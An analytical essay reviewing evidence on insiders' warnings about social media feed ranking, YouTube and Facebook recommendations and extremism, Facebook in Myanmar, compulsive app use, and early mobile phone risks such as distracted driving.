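Stray and colleagues found a smaller effect of 0.027 standard deviations on their overall index of hostility. They tested ten main outcomes, so one borderline result could be due to chance, but all five rankings shifted hostility in the same direction. Of the two rankings with the clearest effects, one added reliable news and the other promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the apps, and their support for political violence did not detectably change.

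Both teams compare their results with the long-term trend, on which 1.5 points equals two and a half years of growing hostility. This comparison makes the effects sound larger than they are. Someone who rated the other party at 20 before Piccardi's trial would typically have rated it at about 22 afterwards.

Gauthier and colleagues found an effect on opinions but none on hostility. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one moved 0.12 SD in a conservative direction on policy and current events. 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who did not. Among people already using the ranked feed, turning it off did not produce the opposite shift. A likely reason is that the ranked feed had led them to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in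 the chronological feed. People who choose a chronological feed may also differ from those who don't.

If Facebook's feed worked the same way as X's, the 2020 trials would have missed its effect on opinions because they only turned the ranking off. This argument is weaker for hostility, which did not change on X even when people turned the ranking on.

The two X studies' results are compatible. Piccardi and colleagues removed about 91% of the hostile posts participants would have seen, while a chronological feed still shows every hostile post from the accounts a user follows. A company could probably reduce hostility a little by demoting hostile posts. It is much less clear that ordinary engagement-based ranking has increased hostility by a similar amount, and no trial has shown that Facebook's 2018 change did.

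### What publishers and parties produced

All these trials changed the feeds of individual users, so they could not test whether ranking changes what publishers and parties write. Suppose 20,000 users out of 200 million get a chronological feed. If insults spread further than policy proposals among all 200 million, a party will keep posting insults. Even if ranking had doubled the number of insults on Facebook, comparing the 20,000 users with a control group would not reveal the increase, because it would affect both groups.

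Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people gradually learn from ranking what to post, so mixed results on short-term persuasion are compatible with serious harm. Those results are just as compatible with no harm, so the claim needs separate evidence. Stray and colleagues expect a change for all users to reduce hostility more than their trial did, partly because politicians and journalists would adapt to it. This seems plausible, but their trial could not measure it.

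The direct evidence comes mainly from the parties themselves. The Polish party's estimate that its posts went from 50% to 80% negative is one team's account of its own behavior, and a party has a reason to blame Facebook for its insults. Still, Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Spain, Taiwan and India, and parties in four countries are unlikely to have invented the same excuse. The Journal also reported that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in 15 months, but this figure is less useful because the period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in the fall of 2017, before Facebook changed its ranking.

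*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) provides the best outside evidence. The researchers collected lists of the public pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed, and analyzed 193 million posts made between 2012 and 2023 on a sample of these pages. In the year after the 2018 change, the political share of posts was 15.5% higher than expected from earlier trends. If the share would otherwise have been 18%, its average for the whole period, it rose to about 21%. The number of political posts hardly changed, so the number of non-political posts must have fallen by roughly 16%.

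Zaman and colleagues interpret this as Facebook filtering out non-political posts. But they counted the posts that pages published, and hiding a post from feeds would not remove it from that count. A better explanation may be that pages about pets, recipes or celebrities lost their audience and posted less. That would support the claim that the ranking changed what people produced, though not in the way the data scientists described. The result does not show whether the political posts became angrier. Zaman and colleagues treat it as evidence of the effect's direction, not a precise estimate, because Facebook made other changes in the same years.

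The data scientists were therefore probably right that the ranking changed what publishers and parties produced, but nobody knows by how much. A company could find out by changing how it ranks posts from a random selection of pages, for all their followers at once, and checking whether those pages started to post differently. Facebook came close to this in 2020, when it was changing the downstream boost in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. But it presumably chose those countries because it feared violence there, so comparing them with calmer countries would reveal little about the ranking's effect.

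## Recommendations, extremist content and mass violence

The trials of ranked feeds measured how ordinary users felt about the other political party. Some people who had built or studied recommendation systems worried that these systems would draw a small number of users into extremist movements by suggesting videos or groups. An average can easily miss such a rare effect. If it happens to one user in 1,000, a trial with 5,000 participants would include about five such users, but a service with two billion users would have two million.

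Insiders gave warnings of this kind about YouTube and Facebook groups. Nearly all the known warnings about Facebook in Myanmar, where people feared mass killing, came from outside the company.

### What YouTube's staff warned about

Guillaume Chaslot worked on YouTube's recommendation software in 2010 and 2011, and one of his main tasks was to increase the time people spent on the site. In WIRED's *The Toxic Potential of YouTube's Feedback Loop*, he wrote that this had "seemed harmless" at the time. He developed his warning after leaving Google, YouTube's owner, when he built a tool to track which videos the site was recommending, so it was not a forecast made at launch.

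The Next Web's *'YouTube recommendations are toxic,' says dev who worked on the algorithm* (2019) sets out Chaslot's argument. The software counted a recommendation as successful if people kept watching. Divisive and sensational videos held their attention, so the software recommended those videos widely, and creators had a reason to make more. Chaslot feared that this would push viewers toward extremes whether they wanted it or not. Google replied that it could not reproduce his results and that his tool did not reflect how recommendations worked.

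The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, an outsider who cited Chaslot's research, made the claim famous in March 2018. Morris pointed out at the time, in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism* (2018), that her own test was informal.

Other staff gave narrower warnings. Before leaving Google in 2016, the engineer Yonatan Zunger proposed that YouTube keep videos that came close to breaking its rules but stop recommending them. Zunger argued that people who post such material quickly learn where the limits are and stay just inside them. YouTube rejected the proposal, according to *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, a Bloomberg report carried by the Daily Herald and based on conversations with more than 20 current and recent employees.

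In October 2017 YouTube's managers proposed paying creators according to how much people watched and interacted with their videos. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, rejected the plan. Two people told Bloomberg he did so partly because he thought it could trap people further in what they already believed, though a third said the plan was simply too complicated. Pichai's prediction can't be tested because the plan never launched. The same is true of any warning that a company acts on in time, so the public record probably understates how often insiders are right.

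### The change in 2019

On January 25, 2019, YouTube announced that it would reduce recommendations of "borderline content" and harmful misinformation, such as false cures and claims that the earth is flat. The videos stayed on the site, and YouTube could still recommend them to a channel's subscribers. The policy was close to what Zunger had proposed at least two years earlier.

In December, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported that Americans were spending 70% less time watching such videos that were recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. If that figure is right, the old system had produced more than three times as much of this viewing as the new one. YouTube also said that borderline videos made up a fraction of 1% of what Americans watched, so the starting point may have been low.

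Chaslot helped test the change from outside. In *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) collected more than 8 million recommendations over 15 months, starting from about 1,000 news and information channels. They estimated that conspiracy videos made up almost 10% of recommendations in late 2018 and about 3% at the low point the following spring. After weighting recommendations by the popularity of the video that led to them, they found that the share had partly rebounded, to 40% below its January 2019 level.

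This is good evidence that the old system spread conspiracy videos and that YouTube could reduce this when it chose to. It is weaker evidence about extremism, because many of the videos were about aliens, the pyramids or biblical prophecy, and political conspiracies accounted for only about one in eight of the conspiratorial recommendations. The researchers also did not use viewing histories or observe what anybody watched.

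### What people watched before the change

The most useful evidence on the old system comes from *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020), which analyzed the browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Three of those four years came before the change.

The researchers found that far-right videos did not become more common as a viewing session went on, and were no more common in long sessions than in short ones. If recommendations gradually led people to extremes, these videos should have become more common as the software had more chances to suggest them. People who mainly watched far-right channels were about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right websites, which suggests that they liked this material both on and off YouTube.

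About 36% of views of far-right channels came directly after another YouTube video and 8% came from the homepage, where YouTube also recommends videos. Recommendations could therefore have prompted up to about 44% of these views, apart from any that played automatically in a background tab. The figures were 51% for left-leaning channels and 41% for centrist ones, so recommendations were not unusually important to far-right channels.

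A rough comparison with these figures suggests that another internal warning probably exaggerated how much people watched "alt-right" videos. In early 2018 a YouTube employee grouped these videos into a hypothetical category and found that its engagement ranked with that of music, sports and gaming. In 2019, far-right channels and the larger group that the researchers call "anti-woke" together accounted for about 1.3% of viewing time. The employee may have counted likes and comments, or defined the category more broadly.

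The study is strong evidence against the claim that YouTube was steadily pushing the typical viewer to the far right, but it can't rule out a slower process among a few people. If someone found a channel through a recommendation and then visited it from a bookmark every day for nine months, the records would show one view that followed a recommendation and hundreds that did not. The researchers also had no data from phones and could not see which videos YouTube had recommended.

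Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, analyzed more than 72 million comments and found that, over years, people consistently moved from commenting on milder channels to commenting on more extreme ones. This fits Chaslot's account better, but commenters are an unusual group and may have moved for other reasons. The researchers also checked the recommendations themselves from May to July 2019, when YouTube had already been changing the system for months. They could reach white nationalist and similar "alt-right" channels only through YouTube's suggestions of channels, not of videos.

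### Why later studies can't settle the matter

For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) recorded what 1,181 Americans watched on YouTube in the second half of 2020 and what the site recommended to them. 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. People who had expressed hostile attitudes to women in a 2018 survey watched far more of this material. 85% of views of these channels came from people who subscribed to at least one of them.

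The researchers then looked for "rabbit holes", cases in which someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without already subscribing to any channel of that type. This happened to 3% of participants, or 1% if only extremist channels count. Most such encounters were probably brief, since non-subscribers who saw any extremist videos spent an average of about two seconds a week on them.

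These results are reassuring about YouTube in 2020, but they can't refute a warning about YouTube in 2016, because the recommendation system changed in between. Anyone the old system led to an extremist channel might also have subscribed by 2020, and would then appear in the data as someone who sought the channel out. Chen and colleagues make this point, and note that even the attitudes measured in 2018 could partly result from earlier viewing.

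The same limit applies to the newer experiments. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), researchers trained automated accounts on real people's viewing histories to separate the effect of recommendations from the effect of users' own choices. Manoel Ribeiro, who also led the 2019 study of commenters, summed up the result by saying that someone who followed recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they usually do (Brown, 2024, *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*).

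For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube's interface and gave some people more partisan recommendations than others. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, they found no detectable effect on polarization. But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average (University of Pennsylvania, *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*), which is too little time to expect anyone to become an extremist.

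Chaslot made one real forecast, in a WIRED essay quoted in ArtsJournal's *Why YouTube's Feedback Loop Is So Toxic* (2019). He predicted that better software would show such videos mainly to people interested in them, so the problem would be harder to notice because others would seldom see or report them. The 2020 data look much as he predicted, but they would also look this way if recommendations did no harm and a few people simply liked extremist videos, so the forecast doesn't help to decide between the two explanations.

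YouTube's main reassurance has a similar weakness. Its officials told the New York Times that people who watched an extreme video were, on average, then recommended more moderate ones, but they would not share the data, according to Hmm Daily's *Shocking YouTube Defense Makes No Sense* (2019). Chen and colleagues found that 41% of the recommendations next to extremist videos led to other extremist channels. The other 59% led to something milder, so the officials' statement could well have been true. People watching ordinary videos were very rarely recommended extremist channels. YouTube's own records of what it recommended before 2019, if it still has them, could answer the question much better than any outside study.

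### Facebook groups and the "Carol" account

Facebook's staff had better data on their own system. In a 2016 presentation, the company researcher Monica Lee wrote that Facebook's recommendation tools accounted for 64% of all "joins" to extremist groups, and concluded that these tools made the problem grow. Lee had also found extremist content in more than a third of large German political groups. The Wall Street Journal made the presentation public in 2020.

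Facebook could see which button people had pressed to join a group, so the 64% figure is good evidence of how they joined. As with the 80% figure for People You May Know, a high share doesn't by itself show that the software favored the harmful cases. It also doesn't show how many people would have stayed away without a recommendation. If half of those who joined this way would have found the group anyway, recommendations caused 32% of the joins, not 64%. Some people also join a group out of curiosity and never read it.

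In 2019 a Facebook researcher created an account for "Carol Smith", a fictional conservative mother from North Carolina. Carol was interested in parenting, Christianity and politics, and followed Fox News and Donald Trump. Within two days Facebook was recommending groups devoted to QAnon, the false theory that Trump was secretly fighting a ring of powerful child abusers. Carol did not join them, but within a week her feed was full of groups and pages that broke the company's rules on hate speech and disinformation, NBC News reported in 2021. A test account in India, also in 2019, produced similar results within three weeks.

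Carol's case shows that Facebook could recommend conspiracy theories to users who had not looked for them. It can't show how often this happened, a point Facebook made when it called Carol one hypothetical user. A real mother in North Carolina would also have had friends, whose posts would have taken up much of her feed. Facebook did add, however, that the research had helped inform its decision to ban QAnon.

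The company banned QAnon groups in October 2020 and soon after stopped recommending political groups. Outside researchers had little chance to test the old recommendations before then, and testing the current ones would have the same problem as the later YouTube studies. The two internal findings support each other, since one follows the recommendations made to a single account and the other counts how many people joined groups through such recommendations. But neither shows whether anyone's beliefs changed after joining.

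### Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, after militants attacked police posts. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. United Nations investigators considered 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate.

People who knew Myanmar had been warning Facebook for years. Aela Callan, a journalist on a fellowship at Stanford, met a Facebook vice president in November 2013 to discuss hate speech in the country. Matt Schissler, an American aid worker, described the danger to company officials in 2014. The next year David Madden, a technology entrepreneur in Myanmar, told staff at Facebook's headquarters that the site risked playing the part that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. Reuters, which reported these meetings in 2018, found that in early 2015 only two people reviewing posts for Facebook could speak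 Burmese.

Evidence of insider foresight is much thinner. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, has described pressing colleagues to take hate speech in Myanmar more seriously, but her account comes from a memoir published in 2025. No publicly known internal document from before August 2017 predicts mass violence there. The Facebook staff who heard the warnings knew of the danger and could have told others, but they seem to have learned of it from outsiders rather than from the company's own research.

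The UN fact-finding mission concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and that its response had been slow and ineffective. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Facebook had commissioned, reached a similar view that November. Facebook agreed that it had not done enough to stop people using the site to incite violence.

Neither inquiry established how much violence the incitement caused. The mission's chair had told reporters that social media played a "determining role", but the mission wrote more cautiously in its report that the extent to which posts had led to violence needed independent study. Myanmar's army had driven out more than 200,000 Rohingya in 1978 and again in the early 1990s, before Facebook existed. In 2012, when very few people in the country were online, violence displaced well over 100,000 people, most of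 them Rohingya.

Soldiers did much of the killing in 2017, presumably under orders that did not depend on what they had read on Facebook. Military personnel had run many of the anti-Rohingya pages, according to a 2018 New York Times investigation. The posts could have had more effect by recruiting civilians to help or by making the campaign popular. In Mandalay in 2014, a false rape accusation that spread on Facebook set off riots in which two people died. The riots subsided after the authorities blocked the site, but they had also imposed a curfew.

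Some of the best causal evidence comes from Germany, a very different country from Myanmar. The economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that when hostility to refugees rose on Facebook, attacks on refugees rose more in towns where more people used the site. This difference largely disappeared during local internet outages, so it's unlikely that these towns were simply more hostile. The finding makes it plausible that posts added to the violence in Myanmar, but we can't tell from it how much they added to a military campaign.

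It is also uncertain whether recommendations were to blame. Callan, Schissler and Madden were mainly concerned about hateful posts that Facebook left up. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that Facebook's ranking had actively amplified them, but much of its evidence on ranking came from documents about how Facebook worked in general. This evidence makes amplification likely but doesn't show how many more people in Myanmar saw the posts because of it.

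### Scoring the warnings

| Warning | Mechanism | Direction | Size | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaslot: YouTube's recommendations push viewers to extremes | Supported for conspiracy videos, unresolved for extremism | Not found for typical viewers, unresolved for a susceptible few before 2019 | Not forecast | Too broad at first, better in 2019 |
| Zunger: YouTube should stop recommending videos that nearly break its rules | Plausible | Supported by YouTube's figures | Not forecast | Not specified |
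| Facebook staff, 2016 and 2019: recommendations lead people to extremist groups | Supported | Supported for joining, unresolved for beliefs | 64% of joins, no outside check | Unresolved |
| Outsiders, 2013–15: hate speech on Facebook could feed violence in Myanmar | Supported for incitement | Probably right | Unresolved | Right |

Zunger's warning was the least dramatic but in some ways the most useful. He proposed that YouTube stop recommending videos that nearly broke its rules. The company could have done this in 2016 without deciding whether its software turned people into extremists, because such videos are poor recommendations either way. The change would also have affected little viewing if, as YouTube later said, these videos made up less than 1% of what people watched.

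## Compulsive use of apps and smartphones

Like Guillaume Chaslot at YouTube, staff at many companies worked to increase the time people spent on their products. Some insiders came to worry about the time itself, whatever people were watching. They often claimed both that people lose control, using an app more than they want to and finding it hard to stop, and that people lose attention, concentrating less well even when doing something else. Either claim can be true without the other. One student might enjoy spending five hours a day on TikTok but be unable to finish a book, while another might hate the habit but study well.

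### Slot machines and endless feeds

While working at Google, Tristan Harris sent about ten colleagues a slide presentation called *A Call to Minimize Distraction and Respect Users' Attention* (2013). Harris recalled in STVP's *Questioning What You Do* (2024) that 150 people had it open at once the next morning, and that it soon reached Larry Page, who ran the company.

Harris compared checking email to playing a slot machine, because unpredictable rewards create habits that are especially hard to break. Part of the reason is that when rewards are rare, it is hard to tell when they have stopped. A few empty checks suggest that the messages have stopped if every earlier check brought a good one. But if only one check in ten does, ten empty checks in a row will happen by chance about a third of the time, so they give little reason to give up.

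He also worried about the lack of friction in feeds that keep loading posts. Readers never reach an end, as they would with a newspaper, where they have to decide what to do next.

The slides contained little data, mainly figures on teenagers' texting and on car accidents. Harris relied instead on his knowledge of design and the psychology of gambling. He also predicted an arms race in which companies would compete by exploiting these weaknesses and could not stop without giving up growth.

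### Later warnings

In November 2017 Sean Parker, an early president of Facebook, said that its founders had wanted to consume as much of people's time and attention as possible. He said they had understood at the time that likes and comments gave users "a little dopamine hit" (dopamine is a brain chemical involved in reward). Days later Chamath Palihapitiya, a Facebook vice president from 2007 to 2011, said that such feedback loops were "destroying how society works". Both remarks appear in the school districts' brief, published by the law firm Lieff Cabraser (2025).

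Parker was speaking from design knowledge, but his example is odd because the like button arrived in 2009, four years after he stepped down as president. Justin Rosenstein, who helped create the button, said that autumn that people often build things with good intentions and cause harm by accident. Parker's remark that "God only knows" what Facebook was doing to children's brains was an intuition and an admission of ignorance. Palihapitiya's claim about society also seems to have been intuition.

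That summer a Facebook intern had surveyed 1,300 users, built a model and concluded that "nearly 200k people" could be called addicted. If the model covered all of Facebook's roughly 2 billion users, that was one in 10,000.

In January 2018 two large Apple shareholders, the investment firm Jana Partners and the Californian teachers' pension fund CalSTRS, wrote to Apple about children's use of iPhones. As investors, they don't count as insiders here. Their letter relied on outside data, mostly survey correlations showing that teenagers who used devices more were worse off. They asked Apple to study the problem and give parents better controls. Apple released its Screen Time tools later that year.

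The TikTok documents, which were based on more data, became public in October 2024 because Kentucky officials had blacked out parts of a lawsuit so poorly that reporters could copy and paste the hidden text. Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024) reported in *States probed TikTok for years* that, by the company's own calculation, a person must watch 260 videos to form a habit. Kentucky's lawyers noted that a video can be as short as 8 seconds, and concluded that an average user is likely to become addicted in under 35 minutes.

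The multiplication is right, but it assumes that people watch only the shortest videos. At 30 seconds each, 260 videos take more than two hours. A habit, such as brushing one's teeth at night, is also not the same as an addiction. TikTok's spokesman said the lawsuit quoted misleadingly from outdated documents.

TikTok's research also found that compulsive use correlated with anxiety, poor memory and lost sleep. One executive worried that the app's algorithm might keep children from sleeping, eating and "looking at someone in the eyes". This was probably intuition, but the effect on sleep is easy to believe, since teenagers used the app for well over an hour and a half a day.

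### How 3% became more than half

In May 2018 Facebook surveyed 20,505 American users and matched their answers with records of what they did on the site. Cheng, Burke and Davis published the results in *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019). They counted people as problematic users only if they reported serious harm from Facebook and also either a lack of control or strong worry about missing posts. For example, they would count a user who said that Facebook hurt their relationships "very much" and that they had "very little or no control" over their time, but not one who sometimes lost sleep and had a little control. 3.1% of users met this definition.

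Mark Zuckerberg received a different summary of the same study in an email, which described problematic use as "55% mild, 3.1% severe", according to the Lieff Cabraser brief. The brief does not define "mild".

A second study in 2019 covered 42,000 people in several countries and also asked about guilt. It put the share with a problem at 12.5%. Another 11% reported frequent harm but only sometimes lacked control. When the study leaked in 2021, news coverage gave the 12.5% as "1 in 8" users, or more than 360 million people, under headlines such as The Week's *Facebook negatively impacts sleep, work, relationships for about 1 in 8 users*.

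| Who counts as having a problem | Where | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm, plus lack of control or worry about missing posts | US, 2018 | 3.1% |
| Frequent harm, plus frequent lack of control or guilt | US, 2019 | about 10% |
| Frequent harm, plus frequent lack of control or guilt | Worldwide, 2019 | 12.5% |
| The same, plus people with frequent harm who sometimes lacked control | Worldwide, 2019 | 23.5% |
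| Any problem, mild or severe | US, 2018 | 58% |

Among Americans on Facebook, 3.1% had a severe problem and another 55% had a milder one. An executive could therefore truthfully say that few users had a severe problem, even though most had some problem, as a critic might point out. The published paper called 3.1% an "upper bound", which the districts' lawyers say was false. Cheng and colleagues meant that stricter academic definitions would give a lower figure. That is fair, but no reader could have guessed from the phrase how many more people had a milder problem.

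Meta had reasonable objections to the higher figure. Its *Measurement Strategy for Problematic Use* (2021) pointed out that asking people how often they find it difficult to manage their time assumes that they do, which could inflate the answers. Raychoudhury's *The WSJ Report Ignores Our Approach to Well-Being Research* (2021) added that the researchers had deliberately widened the definition. But the narrow definition leaves out everyone with a moderate problem. Choosing between the figures requires first deciding how severe a problem must be to warrant action.

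### Testing the mechanism

The 2018 study only partly supports the idea that endless feeds keep people scrolling longer than they intend. Problematic users spent 21.6% more time on Facebook than similar users without a problem. The News Feed took up a 7.7% smaller share of that time, which still works out to about 12% more time in the feed. Problematic users also sent 63% more messages and responded to a larger share of their notifications. Cheng and colleagues thought these results contradicted the picture of people losing hours to unintentional scrolling, but the extra time in the feed means they do so only in part.

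The pattern fits unpredictable social rewards, such as finding out who has replied, somewhat better than a lack of stopping points. It may not apply to TikTok, where people mostly watch strangers' videos. Problematic users were twice as likely to have seen posts about phone or social media addiction, which may have led some to see their own use as addiction.

Meta's staff repeatedly cited Harris's theory. In December 2020, a data scientist with a doctorate in neuroscience wrote that some users were clearly addicted, and compared the app's intermittent rewards to those of slot machines. The data scientist based this opinion on other people's evidence and did not run a new test.

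Two small experiments from outside the companies support the mechanism, but neither tested a social media feed. Nicholas Fitz and colleagues (2019) changed when 237 people received their phone notifications. Those who got them in three predictable batches a day felt more attentive and more in control than those who got them as usual. Harris had proposed batching six years earlier. In an experiment with 76 Netflix users, Brennan Schaffner and colleagues found that people watched less when the next episode did not start by itself.

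### Use that people would rather avoid

To judge how much of the time on an app is unwanted, economists look at whether people choose to restrict themselves. Surveys can't establish this, because people who complain about an app may still prefer it to the alternatives. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song took the economists' approach in a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, published as *Digital Addiction* (2022).

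In one experiment, some participants received an app that let them set daily limits on their own use of social media, web browsers and YouTube. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, though nobody paid them to cut down. Someone with perfect self-control would not need such a limit. Other participants earned $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use, which fell by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less, which suggests that part of their earlier use had been habit.

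Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fitted a model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or about 37 minutes a day for someone who spends two hours on it. The figure is a share of time, not the share of users who are addicted. It also depends on the model, and the participants were volunteers during the first months of the pandemic. Even so, it is probably the best available estimate of how much control people lose. That loss is much larger than the 3.1% figure suggests, but much smaller than the phrase "addicted in 35 minutes" suggests.

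In a 2025 trial by Christoph Pieh and colleagues, students cut their phone use to two hours a day for three weeks, but soon afterward they returned to nearly their old level. This suggests that new habits may not last without a continuing limit.

The evidence on teenagers comes mainly from surveys. In 2023, Meta began surveying 4,000 American teenagers over time. In early results, 28% said they had trouble limiting their use of Instagram, and 37% said they tended to use it without meaning to or noticing. Neither answer was related to how closely their parents supervised them. Close supervision might still help, since parents may supervise more closely when they see a problem, which could hide any benefit.

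Yunyu Xiao and colleagues (2025) followed more than 4,000 American children from about the age of 10 and measured compulsive use separately from screen time. Children whose use of phones or social media was compulsive throughout, or became increasingly so, had roughly two to three times the risk of later suicidal thoughts or behavior. Total screen time at the start of the study did not predict these outcomes, which is a good reason not to treat hours of use as a measure of harm. But one of the questions about compulsion asked whether children used the apps to forget their problems, so the measure may partly reflect existing distress.

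### Lost attention

Harris told colleagues in 2013 that technology was "destroying our kids' ability to focus". The best test of that claim so far involved adults. In a 2025 trial, Noah Castelo and colleagues asked 467 people to block the internet on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and use a computer. Their mood improved, and their scores on a computer test of sustained attention rose by about as much as they would normally fall over ten years of aging.

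Participants' expectations are less likely to affect a timed test than a question about mood, though people who expected to do better may have tried harder. Only about a quarter of participants kept the block on for at least 10 of the 14 days, which may also reflect difficulty controlling their use. If a two-week block can reverse the loss, "destroying" was too strong a word, at least for adults.

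Phones can also distract people without weakening their ability to concentrate. In a trial with nearly 17,000 students, Alp Sungu and colleagues (2025) arranged for colleges in India to collect phones before class, and grades rose by 0.086 standard deviations. That supports a warning about distraction in class, but it doesn't show that phones weaken the ability to concentrate, since students may have learned more only because their phones weren't interrupting them.

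### The dispute over "addiction"

Cheng and colleagues avoided the word "addiction" because experts had not agreed on criteria for diagnosing it. The main psychiatric manuals still do not list social media addiction, although the World Health Organization recognizes gaming disorder. Raychoudhury wrote for Meta that problematic use "does not equal addiction". Researchers at the company were also aware of how the word would sound, and when one asked whether to call the problem addiction, another replied, "we would never want to say that!"

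In Meta's 2022 survey of more than 1,000 mental health professionals, 85% of the Americans said that social media can be addictive. Because clinicians see people who need help, they can attest that severe cases exist but are badly placed to judge how common they are.

Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood (2025) found that 18% of American adults on Instagram thought they were at least somewhat addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. In an experiment, users who were prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control of it. Some of the warnings about addiction may therefore have made the problem slightly worse.

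The dispute continued after a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable in March 2026. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argued that experts reject the premise of the verdicts. An expert report in the litigation, Christakis (2026), distinguishes habitual, compulsive and addictive use. Meta appealed in July, challenging, among other things, the finding that it had designed its platforms to hook young users (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

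The word "addiction" matters less for judging most of the insiders' warnings than either side suggests. The experiments show that many people use these apps more than they would like, but not that many people have an illness. Parker and Harris could be right about the apps' design whether or not many users are ill.

### Reminders and time limits

The companies' main answer was to give users tools. In 2021 Raychoudhury listed nearly ten that Meta had introduced since 2018, including time counters and daily reminders. When dozens of states sued in October 2023, Meta said it had more than 30 tools for teenagers and families, including regular reminders to take breaks, Education Week (2023) reported. By offering such tools, the companies implicitly predicted that people who could see and limit their time would bring it under control. Cheng and colleagues, whose research had informed the first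 tools, wrote that the tools' effect still needed testing.

TikTok tested its main tool, a prompt that appears by default after a teenager has used the app for 60 minutes in a day. Average use fell by 1.4%, from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. The company's stated measure of success was "improving public trust" through media coverage. According to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, Kentucky says in its lawsuit that TikTok had planned to revisit the design if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%, and that an executive approved the tool only on condition that it barely affected the company's core metrics. TikTok's managers therefore seem to have expected a small effect, and they were right, which made their expectation much more accurate than the company's public reassurance.

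Instagram's reminder, Take a Break, reached even fewer people because teenagers had to turn it on. George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, told a jury in August 2026 that about 2 in every 1,000 teenagers who used Instagram each week used such features (Stanciuc, 2026, *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*). At launch in December 2021, Instagram had said that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminder in early tests kept it on. Both figures can be true because the second covers only teenagers who had already set the reminder. If 0.2% of teenagers each saved 30 minutes a day, average use across all teenagers would fall by about four seconds a day.

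Staff proposed turning the reminder on by default. Volichenko testified that Meta rejected the idea because it would lower its core metrics, and that people feared having to explain large declines to several levels of management. Harris had predicted something similar, that companies would be unable to give up features that hold attention. The fear may have been exaggerated. TikTok's prompt was on by default and had little effect, presumably because teenagers could enter a passcode and carry on.

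The limits in the *Digital Addiction* experiment worked better, probably because people chose them in advance and could not easily undo them on the spot. They were also adults who had volunteered for a study of phone use. The default limits and night-time block in Meta's settlement with the states could show whether firmer rules work for teenagers. Schools in England and Wales have tried NOMO, an app that rewards pupils for cutting down together. The trial ended in March 2026, but its registry entry, the Behavioural Insights Team's *NOMO app and teenage social media use* (2025), had no posted results. The trial's main measure is the pupils' own estimate of their time, which may fall after months of encouragement even if their use does not.

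| Forecast | Based on | Mechanism | Direction | Size | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris: unpredictable rewards and endless feeds weaken control | Design knowledge | Partly supported | Supported | Not forecast | Supported for adults, less clear for teenagers |
| Harris: technology destroys children's ability to focus | Mostly intuition | Plausible | Supported for adults | Probably overstated | Unresolved |
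| Palihapitiya: feedback loops are destroying society | Intuition | Unresolved | Unresolved | Too vague to score | Too vague to score |
| Companies: reminders and limits will let users manage their time | Little testing at first | Weak when easy to ignore | Slightly right | Greatly overstated | Few teenagers used the optional tools |

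## Mobile phones: driving accidents and cancer

People in the mobile phone industry worried about physical dangers from phones decades before anyone worried about compulsive smartphone use. Engineers warned that drivers on the phone might crash, and they were right, though they had almost no data at the time. An industry-funded research program that cost about $27 million led its head to warn companies that radiation from handsets might cause brain tumors, but later studies have mostly failed to find this harm.

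### A lock on the dial

Martin Cooper, the Motorola engineer who led the work on the first handheld mobile phone, says that in the early 1960s he warned a Michigan state commission about phones in cars. He told the story to Matt Richtel of the New York Times, whose article the Honolulu Star-Bulletin also ran as *Evolution of cellphones closely tied to cars* (2009). Cooper recalled saying that drivers should keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel and, when asked for a remedy, suggesting "a lock on the dial" to prevent dialing while driving.

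This would be one of the earliest forecasts by any technology insider, about 20 years before mass-market cellular service began in 1983. In the 1960s New York City had 2,000 mobile phone customers, who typically waited half an hour for a call to go through. The account rests on Cooper's memory almost half a century later, and people tend to overestimate how much they foresaw. But he also admitted that he had not expected distracted driving to become so common, which makes the account easier to believe.

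Later engineers noticed the risk but mostly did not pursue it. Bob Lucky, an executive director at Bell Labs from 1982 to 1992, knew that drivers on the phone were not fully watching the road, but he gave it little thought and did not discuss it. In 1990 David Strayer, a junior researcher at the phone company GTE, asked a supervisor whether the company should study the problem. He recalls the supervisor answering, "Why would we want to know that?"

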